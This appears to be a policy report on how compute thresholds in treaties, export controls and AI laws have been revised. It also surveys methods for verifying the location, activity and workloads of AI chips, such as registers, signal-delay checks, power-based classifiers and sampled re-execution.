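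Even an approved type of equipment can take years to install. The US Air Force planned to fit digital sensors to its aircraft in three years, but The War Zone's *Air Force Is Down To One Tired Old Jet* reports that the expected completion slipped to February 2021 and the estimated cost rose to $43.9 million. The United States left the treaty in November 2020, before the work was due to finish. Russia announced two months later that it would begin withdrawing too, according to SIPRI.

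The treaty's commission had an unusual way of forcing updates, which was to put expiry dates on its decisions. Those on video, infrared sensors and recording media were due to expire at the end of 2005. A working group on sensors, which had last met in 1997, reconvened in February 2005 to rewrite them for newer technology, as a member recalled in OSCE (2010). An expiry date puts pressure on governments that would otherwise leave an old rule alone. However, it would be risky for a compute threshold, because if the parties failed to agree on a new number, they would be left without one. A safer version would replace an expired threshold with a stricter one that the parties had agreed in advance.

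#### The test-ban monitoring network

The test-ban treaty has different procedures for small and large changes to its monitoring network. Under the text published by the Government of Canada, the treaty organisation's staff can change operating manuals if at least 34 of the 51 members of its Executive Council approve. Changes to the number or location of stations follow the same steps as technical changes under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the countries directly affected must also agree. The Council should normally recommend that such a change take effect immediately instead of after 180 days. If a station breaks down, the Director-General can arrange temporary cover for up to a year with the agreement of the Council and the countries affected.

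Adding a new kind of sensor to the network would require a full amendment, which any member can veto. The network uses four technologies, which detect vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. The treaty mentions satellites and detectors for electromagnetic pulses as possible additions, but these would also need an amendment. Because the treaty is not in force, nobody has been able to use these procedures, so there is no record of how long they take.

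The rule protects governments from intrusive methods they never accepted, but it limits the network to technologies chosen in 1996. Methods for monitoring AI chips are much less mature, so a similar rule would be a serious handicap there. Drafters could instead specify what inspectors are allowed to learn, such as the size of a training run, and let a technical body approve new ways to measure it within those limits.

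### Why some changes were faster

The quick changes to the Chemical Weapons Convention were also less contentious. One shortened the notice period for a few milligrams of toxin and another concerned a medicine factory in Libya, and neither threatened any country's security. They may have passed quickly as much because of their subject as because of the procedure, and three cases are too few to separate the two effects. Approval by silence probably helped, since most governments had no reason to act and the procedure did not require them to.

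Written criteria for the list also helped. The governments that wanted to add Novichoks could cite existing guidelines for what belongs on Schedule 1, and the Director-General could evaluate both proposals against them. Open Skies members had less to build on when they turned to digital sensors. When their working group reconvened in 2005, they had no agreed format for exchanging digital data.

The Salisbury attack led to a proposal within eight months, after members had left the schedules alone for more than two decades. But it also made the update part of a dispute between Russia and the countries that accused it, which gave Russia a reason to object. A serious AI incident could have both effects if a company in one of the leading countries had trained the model. Changes to a compute threshold are likely to be contested in any case, so a regime that copied Article XV should plan for closer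 to 600 days than 360.

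## How compute thresholds in national law have been revised

A national government can change its own compute limit without the consent of nearly 200 treaty members, so it should be able to move faster. The United States has the longest record of doing so, having restricted exports of powerful computers by their speed since the early 1990s. Officials raised that limit seven times in about ten years, but they took more than ten years to replace the unit of measurement after an official study first found it inadequate.

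### Export limits for high-performance computers

The United States restricted exports of high-performance computers because foreign governments could use them to simulate nuclear explosions and design weapons, as McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) explain in the Congressional Research Service report *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*. Exporters needed a licence to sell any machine above a limit expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Like FLOP/s, MTOPS is a rate, so it measures the speed of a machine rather than the total compute used in a training run. The General Accounting Office's *Export Controls* (1998) cautioned that this theoretical figure did not give a computer's actual performance on any particular task.

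From 1996, the government sorted countries into four tiers. The table shows the general limits that applied before then and the limits for tier 3, which included China, India and Russia.

| Date of announcement | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Limit for military buyers (MTOPS) | Increase in the civilian limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | 195 | – |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 7.7 times |
| October 1995 (in force from January 1996) | 7,000 | 2,000 | 4.7 times |
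| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 | 1.8 times |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 | 1.6 times |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | 1.4 times |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | 3.0 times |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | 2.2 times |

The limit rose 974-fold in about ten years, roughly doubling every year on average. Officials left the tier 3 limits unchanged for three and a half years after they took effect in January 1996, then raised them five times in 30 months, multiplying the civilian limit by 27. By 2004, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, an ordinary new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so the 1996 limit would have applied to many office machines.

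Officials wanted the export limit to follow the market. *High Performance Computers* (2002), a chapter in an official American report on export controls, explains that the limit should sit just above what risky buyers could already get from other countries. Such a limit could only rise as computers improved, and the industry had good reason to ask for increases. An AI threshold meant to catch a fixed level of danger would have to fall as algorithms improved, giving companies reason to resist the changes.

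### The report to Congress and the waiting period

Congress took back some control over these increases in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 1998, which became law in November 1997. Lawmakers were worried about proliferation. Russia, for example, had reportedly evaded the licence rules to obtain 16 IBM computers for the laboratory where Soviet scientists had designed the hydrogen bomb.

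Under the act, an exporter had to notify the Commerce Department before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If any of four government departments objected within ten days, the sale needed a licence. The President could raise this level, but he had to send Congress a report justifying the change, and the new level took effect only 180 days later. Congress cut the wait to 60 days in October 2000.

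President Clinton reported an increase in the notification level to 28,000 MTOPS at the end of August 2000, but because of the 180-day wait it did not take effect until 28 February 2001. By then he had already announced a further increase to 85,000, under the shorter wait. That level applied from 20 March, so the 28,000 level lasted 20 days. The licence limit in the table rose to 28,000 immediately in August, because the 180-day wait applied only to the notification level.

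Each report had to cover whether other countries already sold comparable machines, all their military uses, and how those uses affected American security. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that year's two reports inadequate. Both reports covered computers only individually, although people could link cheap, unrestricted machines into a cluster. Engineers had already built clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit.

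The 2002 increase relied on a report that predicted servers running at about 190,000 MTOPS would be widely available by early 2002 and named ten companies that would make them. When auditors contacted the companies, only Unisys was producing one, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002). The prediction had come from the computer industry, whose lobbying coalition had asked for the increase. Commerce officials said they had not commissioned a formal study of foreign availability because the industry had made its case informally, and senior officials later said they lacked the resources for one.

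The same report claimed that the computers would be of little use to countries without experience using them for weapons. It did not discuss China and Russia, which had that experience. Defense officials told the auditors that the new threshold had been determined by the market and by what the government believed it could control.

This does not prove that 190,000 MTOPS was the wrong threshold. The State Department replied that clusters had made these computers impossible to control anyway, although a Defense Department analysis had concluded that a cluster was less capable than a single powerful machine. Licensing also stopped very few sales. In 2001, the Commerce Department approved 15 of the 16 applications it received for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS.

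The increase took effect on schedule despite the inadequate report, and GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the next report also failed to meet all three requirements. The waiting period gave Congress time to read the evidence but did not make anyone produce good evidence. A stronger rule for training compute would keep the old threshold in force until an independent body confirmed that the analysis was complete.

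### Replacing the metric

Doubts about MTOPS predated most of the increases. A Stanford study for the Commerce and Defense departments concluded in 1995 that technical progress had made MTOPS a poor basis for export controls. GAO thought the study had significant limitations, but by 2000 government experts and industry representatives were telling its auditors that the measure was "outdated and invalid". When Clinton raised the limit in January 2001, he said he favoured ending the controls altogether because there was no meaningful standard for them. The 1998 act obliged him to keep them, and in 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing those provisions.

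The main technical complaint about MTOPS was that it could give a supercomputer with vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, the same score as a collection of ordinary processors that was much less useful for weapons research. The formula also counted operations on short numbers, which had become common in cheap processors for handling sound and video. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, wrote in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) that counting these operations could overstate a machine's scientific capability by as much as a factor of two.

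Experts had been suggesting alternatives since 1999. One was to count processors, and others would have added the speed of memory or of the connections between processors. Each suggestion was either hard to define or required more confidential data from manufacturers. A government review of computer controls began in 2001, but Defense officials told GAO in 2002 that it had no deadline. The Defense and Energy departments assessed their own needs in 2004. In April 2005, the United States proposed a new formula to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group of 40 countries that coordinates export controls. The group agreed in December, the President reported to Congress in February 2006, and the new rule took effect on 24 April.

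The new metric, adjusted peak performance, counts only operations on 64-bit numbers and gives vector processors more weight:

Adjusted peak performance = 0.9 × speed of vector processors + 0.3 × speed of other processors

The formula takes speeds in trillions of FLOP/s and gives a result in weighted teraflops. The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops, which a vector machine reached at about 0.83 trillion FLOP/s and a non-vector machine at 2.5 trillion.

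Officials also had to convert every smaller limit elsewhere in the regulations. For each one, they found a chip that matched the old number, applied the new formula to it and rounded up. During this work they corrected a limit of 500 MTOPS in the rules on processing licence applications. The bureau said officials had "repeatedly overlooked" this limit while raising the main one. A law avoids this mistake if it defines its threshold once and refers to that definition everywhere else.

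After 2006, changes to the limit became routine again. The United States raised it under the new formula in 2012 and 2016, seven and nine months after the international decisions behind each change (Federal Register, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, 2012; *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, 2016). Other updates were slower. For example, the Wassenaar countries agreed to a higher limit in December 2009, but the President's report did not reach Congress until February 2011 (Visual Compliance, *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*).

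National governments can raise a threshold before such a group does, as the United States did in 2002 when it moved to 190,000 MTOPS while the other members stayed at 28,000. State Department officials feared that this would make later agreement harder. The group nevertheless changed its list that December, and the United States updated its main control list to match a year later, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003).

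### Performance limits for AI chips

The 2006 formula was a poor fit for AI because it ignored operations on short numbers, such as 16-bit ones, and developers now train AI models mostly with those operations. An H100 chip performs about 15 times as many operations per second at 16 bits as at 64. The United States therefore needed another metric when it decided to restrict AI chips in October 2022.

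The first rule covered chips that crossed two thresholds, a performance score of 4,800 and a data transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second between the chip and other chips. The score is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores 990 × 16 = 15,840. It scores the same at 8 bits, because it works twice as fast on numbers half as long, so this measure avoids the weakness of the H100-equivalent.

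NVIDIA's A100 exceeded both thresholds. For Chinese customers, the company sold the A800, which calculated just as fast but exchanged data more slowly, at 400 gigabytes per second. The slower rate made it legal to export without a licence, although buyers could still use it to train large models.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the rule 383 days after the first version. It dropped the transfer rate, kept the score threshold of 4,800, and added performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without this measure, a buyer could have avoided the limit by combining many smaller chips, much as earlier buyers had combined ordinary computers.

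NVIDIA then designed the H20, which scores 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which the 2023 restrictions began for chips of its density. The government told the company in April 2025 that the H20 needed a licence anyway, but relented in July. In January 2026, the government began to consider sales of more powerful chips to China case by case if they scored below 21,000 and their memory transferred less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. Officials had considered and rejected using memory speed to assess computers two decades earlier.

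Manufacturers can design products to fall just within any published limit, and AI developers could likewise plan a training run to stop just below a compute threshold. Changing the metric closes one loophole, but companies will look for another, so regulators should expect to revise the metric more than once.

### Thresholds in AI laws

Current AI laws mostly base their compute thresholds on the total computation used in a training run. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues argue in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* that such a threshold should serve as a first filter and come with a way to update it. Lawmakers have provided for updates in different ways.

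| Rule | Threshold | Who reviews it | Schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | The European Commission, which can also change it | When necessary, with a review of the whole Act by August 2029 |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations | The Department of Technology, which advises the legislature | Every year, starting by 1 January 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | No separate reviewer of the number is confirmed | An oversight office reports every year on its work |
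| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26 operations | The Secretary of Commerce, who could also change it | Regularly, as needed |

#### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its provider must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report incidents. A provider can argue that its model should not be classified this way, and the Commission can add a model that falls below the threshold, so an outdated threshold does less harm here than it would under a ban.

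Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, for example when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The Commission would do this through a delegated act, a measure it adopts under powers granted by the law. The European Parliament and the member states' governments would have three months to object, and either could extend this to six. If neither objected, the new threshold would apply without a new law.

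The Act sets no interval for the Commission to review the threshold. It requires an annual review of the lists of prohibited and high-risk uses, and a report on the whole Act by 2 August 2029 and every four years after that. The Commission could change the threshold much sooner, but this timetable does not require it to consider a change before 2029. As of December 2026, there is no sign that it has changed the threshold.

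The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, ran a pool of 15 outside experts on general-purpose AI between September 2024 and June 2025. *Training Compute Thresholds*, by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), is one of the experts' six studies. It gives their own opinions, which do not bind the Commission.

Erben and colleagues recommend using the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models and reviewing it regularly. They advise against using it to track a fixed level of capability, because better algorithms make that harder every year. Roughly 30 models had passed the threshold by 2025, so it is already too low to pick out only the top 10 to 20. A regulator who wanted to catch every model with a given dangerous capability would instead conclude that it is too high. The Commission therefore has to decide what the threshold is for before it can decide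 whether to raise or lower it.

Much of the study instead deals with what counts as training computation, which can matter as much as the threshold itself. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 10^25 FLOP each and merges them into one larger model. Adding them up gives 10^26 FLOP, but the experts recommend counting only the largest of the ten, which gives 10^25. They acknowledge that a developer could use this rule to hide computation, though they have seen no evidence that this would become common.

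Another difficulty is whether to count the computation used to make synthetic data, which is training material produced by other AI models. The experts would exclude it, partly because auditors would struggle to identify such data and trace it to a model. The preamble of the AI Act, however, lists synthetic data generation among the model-enhancing methods whose computation should count. Choosing one reading over the other would change which models the law covers, even if the threshold stayed at 10^25.

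#### California and New York

In September 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, the state's first attempt at a compute threshold. The bill would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. It would also have let a state agency set a new threshold by regulation from 2027.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. By 1 January 2027 and every year after that, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions, including the compute threshold, but only the legislature can change them.

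The law requires the department to consider technical developments, scientific literature, international standards and the views of companies, academics and open-source developers. The department should also prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let a developer know before training whether the law will apply. These criteria favour a compute threshold over a capability test. The first recommendations are due within weeks, and there is no sign that the threshold has changed since the law took effect in January 2026.

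New York's legislature passed its RAISE Act in June 2025, and the governor signed it that December after negotiating amendments. The original bill combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a test of how much the developer had spent on computation. Before the law had applied to anyone, the amendments replaced the spending test with the same $500 million revenue test as California's but kept the compute threshold.

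The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and publish annual reports. Those reports would be a natural place to recommend a new threshold, although the legislature would normally have to pass another law to change the definition.

#### Federal rules in the United States

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 was the first government measure to set a threshold for training computation, according to Pistillo and colleagues. Companies had to tell the government if they were training a model with more than 10^26 operations. A lower threshold of 10^23 applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and a separate one applied to large computing clusters.

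These numbers were meant to be temporary. The order required the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and to update them regularly. In September 2024, the department proposed a rule that kept the threshold of 10^26 operations for training runs but raised the connection speed in the definition of a cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. The department had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after it was issued. A president can issue an executive order quickly and amend it easily, but the next president can revoke it, which removes both the threshold and the process for reviewing it.

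The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in both houses of Congress in May 2025, would require exporters of advanced AI chips to include a way to verify the chips' location. The reviews it requires would cover security methods rather than a compute threshold. As introduced, the bill would have the Commerce and Defense departments study further security mechanisms, then assess new ones each year for a limited period and report to Congress. There is no confirmation that Congress had enacted the bill by December 2026.

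### Changing the number and changing the metric

Officials raised the tier 3 limit on computer exports five times between November 1995, when the Stanford study criticized the MTOPS metric, and 2006, when MTOPS was replaced. This seems to show that a threshold is much easier to change than its metric, but most of the delay came before anyone had agreed on a replacement. The United States proposed a formula to the Wassenaar countries in April 2005, and the change was complete a year later. The American rule followed their agreement by just over four months, a shorter gap than for several later changes that only raised the threshold.

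Raising the limit may have helped the old metric survive. Each increase removed licence requirements from the machines that companies most wanted to sell, which reduced the pressure for a proper review. Officials could treat the limit as up to date although it was still a poor guide to which computers mattered for weapons. GAO had warned in 2000 that a higher limit would not solve this problem, and the government raised the limit twice more before it changed the metric.

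With AI chips, the government replaced part of the metric in about a year. It had several advantages over the officials who dealt with MTOPS. One agency could issue the rule without first persuading other countries, the A800 was an obvious example of what had gone wrong, and the new restrictions fell on foreign buyers. A rule that tightened limits on a government's own AI companies would probably meet more resistance at home, and the export record has no example of one.

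The European Commission can amend the 10^25 threshold and add other indicators of a model's capability through a delegated act, but dropping training compute as the basis of the presumption would probably require a new law. California's department can recommend changing the threshold or the metric, but the legislature has to pass either change.

Regulators can change part of the metric without new legislation, because they have to interpret what counts as training. In the example of the ten merged models, two counting rules give totals that differ tenfold, as large as the gap between the European threshold and the American ones. A scheduled review of the exponent alone would miss this difference, so it should also cover the counting rules and apply them to a few real models to see which ones the law still covers.

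## How monitors can tell what AI chips are doing

To apply any limit on training compute, monitors have to know where the AI chips are, whether they are running, and what they are computing. Governments could start checking the first two now by letting inspectors into data centres. Methods for checking what chips are computing are mostly in development, and the most detailed tests with outside sensors used a single chip.

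### Registers and the supply chain

The simplest record of where chips are is a register of each chip's owner and location. New chips are fairly easy to register because few companies can make them. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) sort the verification measures in eight proposals for AI agreements and ask when each type would stop working. They note that TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that frontier AI chips need, and that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the necessary high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors could therefore follow each chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. Governments would halt production at any plant they could not track.

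Chips already in use are harder to account for. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. But knowing who owns a chip does not show where it is, and the large data centres that Epoch identified held only 15% of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that further tracing would still leave around a million chips unaccounted for. If those chips were as fast as H100s, one in a thousand of them could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in 23 days.

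A register also has to stay accurate after the first sale. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and it can be diverted at each sale. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. In October 2026, US authorities arrested a man on charges of sending servers worth more than $300 million to China with paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore, according to *A la caza del chip de IA* (El Español, 2026). American officials have also hidden tracking devices in shipments they considered risky, according to a Reuters story quoted in *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (Reason, 2025). Hidden trackers work for a few suspicious shipments, but a register of millions of chips needs a routine check.

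Plan A, a proposal for the United States and China to regulate AI together, would make chip factories, buyers and data centres register and accept inspections. Buyers would also need permission to resell chips. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares these rules to the American rules for addictive medicines and guesses that they would raise chip prices by a few percent.

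Satellites can help find chips missing from a register, but only in large facilities. Data centres are recognisable mainly by their cooling equipment, which looks less unusual in smaller facilities. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions with the time each facility would need for a run of 10^24 FLOP at half its peak speed.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible from outside | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
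|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant, unusual for a building of this size | 2.3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels | 23 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 8 months |

In one test, a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their estimate of what satellites can find rests on this single study, and that intelligence agencies may do better. But they do not rule out that a government could hide a facility of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents. MIRI's draft treaty limits clusters to 16 H100s, far below anything a satellite could pick out, so it would depend almost entirely on registers, inspections and informants.

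### Location by signal delay

Inspectors can check a register remotely by timing a signal. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip adds at most 100 kilometres to the chip's possible distance. If a reply over fibre takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres from the server. For a limit that holds however the signal travels, inspectors would use the speed of light in a vacuum, which gives 1,500 kilometres.

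Processing and detours add delay, which makes a chip look farther away than it is. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is near the server, but a slow one does not show that somebody has moved it. Inspectors can narrow down the area by using several servers. The check can reveal only a chip's general location, so operators disclose relatively little.

Verifying a chip's location with a stored key depends on the key staying secret. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, identify this as the main security problem, because anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying each chip by its hardware characteristics instead of a stored key.

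Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared this method with the alternatives in an October 2026 report. They assessed five categories of method for locating exported chips:

- physical inspections
- inspections by mail
- inspections by video
- inventory management tools
- geolocation, which includes signal delay, satellite positioning and the layout of the networks a chip connects to

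A method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and signal delay met all four criteria, as Feldgoise explained in an interview with Tavenner. All the other methods failed the security criterion.

The CSET researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs. In every scenario, signal delay detected at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections. But Feldgoise said signal delay has serious limitations, and the researchers recommend inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up on suspicious results.

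These findings concern smuggling, where a check is useful if it produces leads and makes smuggling more expensive. Under a treaty, monitors would face governments that may have physical control of the chips and far more resources than a smuggler. They would also need to find nearly all the missing chips, because a thousand could be enough for a prohibited training run. Signal-delay checks would probably be worth having under a treaty, but the simulations do not show that they would be sufficient.

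Location verification is fairly close to use. Engineers have demonstrated it on H100s, according to Dorsey (2026) in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* concluded that a software-only version was feasible and relatively cheap, and that it would work better alongside a central chip register.

### Whether the chips are running

A chip without power cannot train anything, so inspectors on site can confirm that no training is happening with fairly simple equipment. They can cut the supply to a whole facility at a single point and check that it stays off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as a last resort that remains reliable when other methods leave doubt.

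David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably require shutting data centres down, because the tools for checking their work are not ready. Better tools would let the data centres turn back on. David is not a specialist and used AI for much of the research, but Scher and Thiergart had reached a similar view two years earlier. They judged that most of the methods they examined needed years of development, and that physical access could often substitute for them.

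Electricity use is the best sign of activity from a distance. Data centres draw a high, nearly constant load, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. The electricity ends up as heat, so the cooling equipment provides much the same information. Neither shows that the machines are AI chips, since cryptocurrency mines, smelters and chip factories also draw large, steady loads.

Running time also limits how much training a site could have done. On H100s running at half their peak speed, a training run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 561,000 chip-hours, however many chips share the work. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.3 million chip-hours available in a month. To rule out a hidden run of that size within the month, inspectors would have to account for all but 7.7% of them. If the operator could spread the run over a year, inspectors would have to account for all but 0.64% of that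 year's chip-hours. Scher and Thiergart use the term "compute accounting" for checking that enough of the chip-hours went to what the operator declared.

### Reading the work from power use

Monitors mainly need to distinguish training from inference, which is the use of a finished model to produce answers. Their power use often differs. In training, many chips work in step and reach peak power together, whereas power use in inference depends on when people send requests. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure Planning*, cite a study of cloud data centres that measured this difference. It found that operators who fill a site with servers until their peaks just fit the power supply have about 3% to spare with training and about 21% with inference. Such averages help in planning a power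 supply, but an operator with something to hide could make them less informative.

Readings from a single chip show more detail. Each training step ends with an update to the model's parameters, which doesn't happen during inference. Power use dips briefly during the update because the chip spends most of that time moving data to and from memory.

Chips already report their power use, temperature and clock speed. Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari used these readings in 2026 to detect training on nine types of chip, with about 98% accuracy. Their detection rate fell to 43% against the most difficult disguise they tried. A more basic problem is that the operator's own software collects these readings and could report false ones.

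In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this problem with a sensor that the inspector would own. They clamped a probe around the power cable of one NVIDIA H200, a successor to the H100, and made 930 five-second recordings. The recordings covered training and inference with 17 language models, plus 25 other kinds of activity. A classifier distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

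They also made 680 recordings of training disguised as inference in four different ways. For each disguise, they tested a classifier that had learned only from the other three. It detected at least 99% of the training in three cases and 48% to 88% in the fourth, depending on the model. Adding a rule that looked for the dip in power raised detection in the fourth case to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, so a hidden run would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long, giving inspectors more time to find it.

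*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used the same type of sensor and chip, but its classifier learned only what the declared work looked like and flagged everything else. Inspectors using this method would not have to predict how an operator might disguise training. The study recorded 23.4 hours of idling, inference and training, including five attempts at disguise, and the classifier flagged at least 99.9% of the training in each group. When it ran continuously, it detected all 188 complete episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

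One alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate. But if 10,000 chips each produced a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive more than 1,100 an hour. They could respond only when many chips raised an alarm at the same time, since a large training run needs many chips, but a test on one chip cannot show how well this would work.

The results also depend on the recording of declared work. Kimpson found that leaving out one type of declared work usually caused constant alarms, so inspectors would at least know that something was wrong. With other faults in the recording, the monitor missed training and gave no warning. Inspectors can test the monitor with known training, but this does not reveal every fault. They would also need a new recording whenever the operator introduced a new kind of permitted work, which could happen much more often than any scheduled review.

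In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that classifying work by power use would probably be difficult against a well-resourced government. The 2026 tests are more encouraging but not conclusive. Both external-sensor studies used one chip of one type. Kimpson's model had 168 million parameters, far fewer than a frontier model, and the study did not test the disguise that gave Gargiulo and Kulp the most trouble or an operator who adapts to the detector.

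### Limiting and sampling network traffic

MIRI's draft would let inspectors limit the connections between chips. During a large training run, the chips have to keep sharing corrections to the model. In the simplest form of distributed training, a model with 100 billion parameters produces 200 gigabytes of corrections per update if each value takes two bytes. A one-gigabit-per-second connection would take 27 minutes to carry them. An answer of 1,000 tokens is only a few kilobytes, so it would cross the same connection almost instantly.

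Inspectors could therefore allow fast connections within a group of chips but only slow ones between groups. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips whose outside connection can carry text but not training corrections. Such a limit would probably need only minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to see the operator's code. They would need physical access, however, to be confident that there were no hidden connections.

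A limit on connections prevents one kind of work but doesn't show what the chips are doing. Inspectors could get evidence of that by also recording some of the traffic. In the discussion of *a system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, one participant describes a system that reads network links at unpredictable times, so the operator cannot know which link inspectors will choose. The participant recommends starting with inference and auditing finished models until methods for checking training are ready.

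### Signed reports from the chip

Some chips can produce a signed report about the software they are running. The chip calculates a short code, called a hash, from the software and signs it with a secret key built into the hardware. An inspector checks the signature using the manufacturer's public key, then compares the hash with that of the approved software. Even a small change to the software would produce a different hash.

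Remote attestation, in which a chip uses a built-in key to sign a report of the software it is running, lets an inspector check that software without seeing the operator's data. The inspector still has to know what the approved software does, and has to trust the manufacturer and the security of the key. That trust would be a difficult point between the United States and China, since American companies design most of the chips.

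NVIDIA already offers confidential computing on its Hopper chips, which include the H100, and on its newer Blackwell chips. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers it usable on a limited scale for work that is not very sensitive, but extremely sensitive work would require serious investment in data-centre security. Scher and Thiergart also warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a determined government.

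A stronger design would place a separate secure processor next to each AI chip. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared work, and control the chip's connections to other chips. A protective enclosure would destroy the chip if it detected tampering. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

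### Re-running samples of declared work

Inspectors can check an operator's account of its work by repeating some of that work. The operator keeps a record of each piece of work, including the software, the input data, and the state of the model before and after. Inspectors choose pieces at random, run them again on computers they trust, and compare the results with the record. If the chips were doing something else, the two should differ.

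Suppose a fraction f of the declared work is false and inspectors check n random samples. The chance that one sample is genuine is 1 - f, so the chance that all of them are genuine is (1 - f)^n. The probability of finding at least one false sample is therefore:

Chance of detection = 1 - (1 - f)^n

| False share of the work | 10 samples | 50 samples | 100 samples | 300 samples | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
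|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 63% | 95% | 299 |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | 99% | Over 99.9% | 59 |
| 10% | 65% | 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 29 |

If the operator of the data centre with 10,000 H100s hid a training run of 10^24 FLOP among a month's declared work, 7.7% of the chip-hours would be falsely declared. Treaty inspectors would need to check only 38 samples of one chip-hour each for a 95% chance of catching it. If better algorithms allowed a run a third as large to produce an equally capable model, inspectors would need 116 samples for the same chance of catching that run. The number of checks needed is therefore roughly inversely proportional to the threshold.

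The calculation assumes that the samples are independent, that every piece of work is equally likely to be selected, and that re-running a false sample always exposes it. If re-running exposed only 80% of false samples, 59 samples would give a 91% chance of catching work that was 5% false, instead of 95%. The operator must also hand over the complete record before knowing which pieces inspectors will choose.

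Genuine work must also pass the test. Two chips can produce slightly different results from the same calculation because they round numbers in a different order, so inspectors have to decide how large a difference to accept. A stricter limit catches more false work but also leads to more false accusations. The samples come only from declared work on known chips, so inspectors still need the register and compute accounting to find everything else.

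Finding somewhere to re-run the samples is probably a bigger obstacle than the number of samples, because the records may contain an operator's most valuable secrets, including the model itself. Scher and Thiergart propose a data centre that all parties trust not to leak these secrets, and call this "a tall order". More than 100 researchers and engineers met in May 2026 to discuss evidence about AI systems, and their subjects included re-running, confidential computing and analogue sensors, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

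### Adding methods to installed chips

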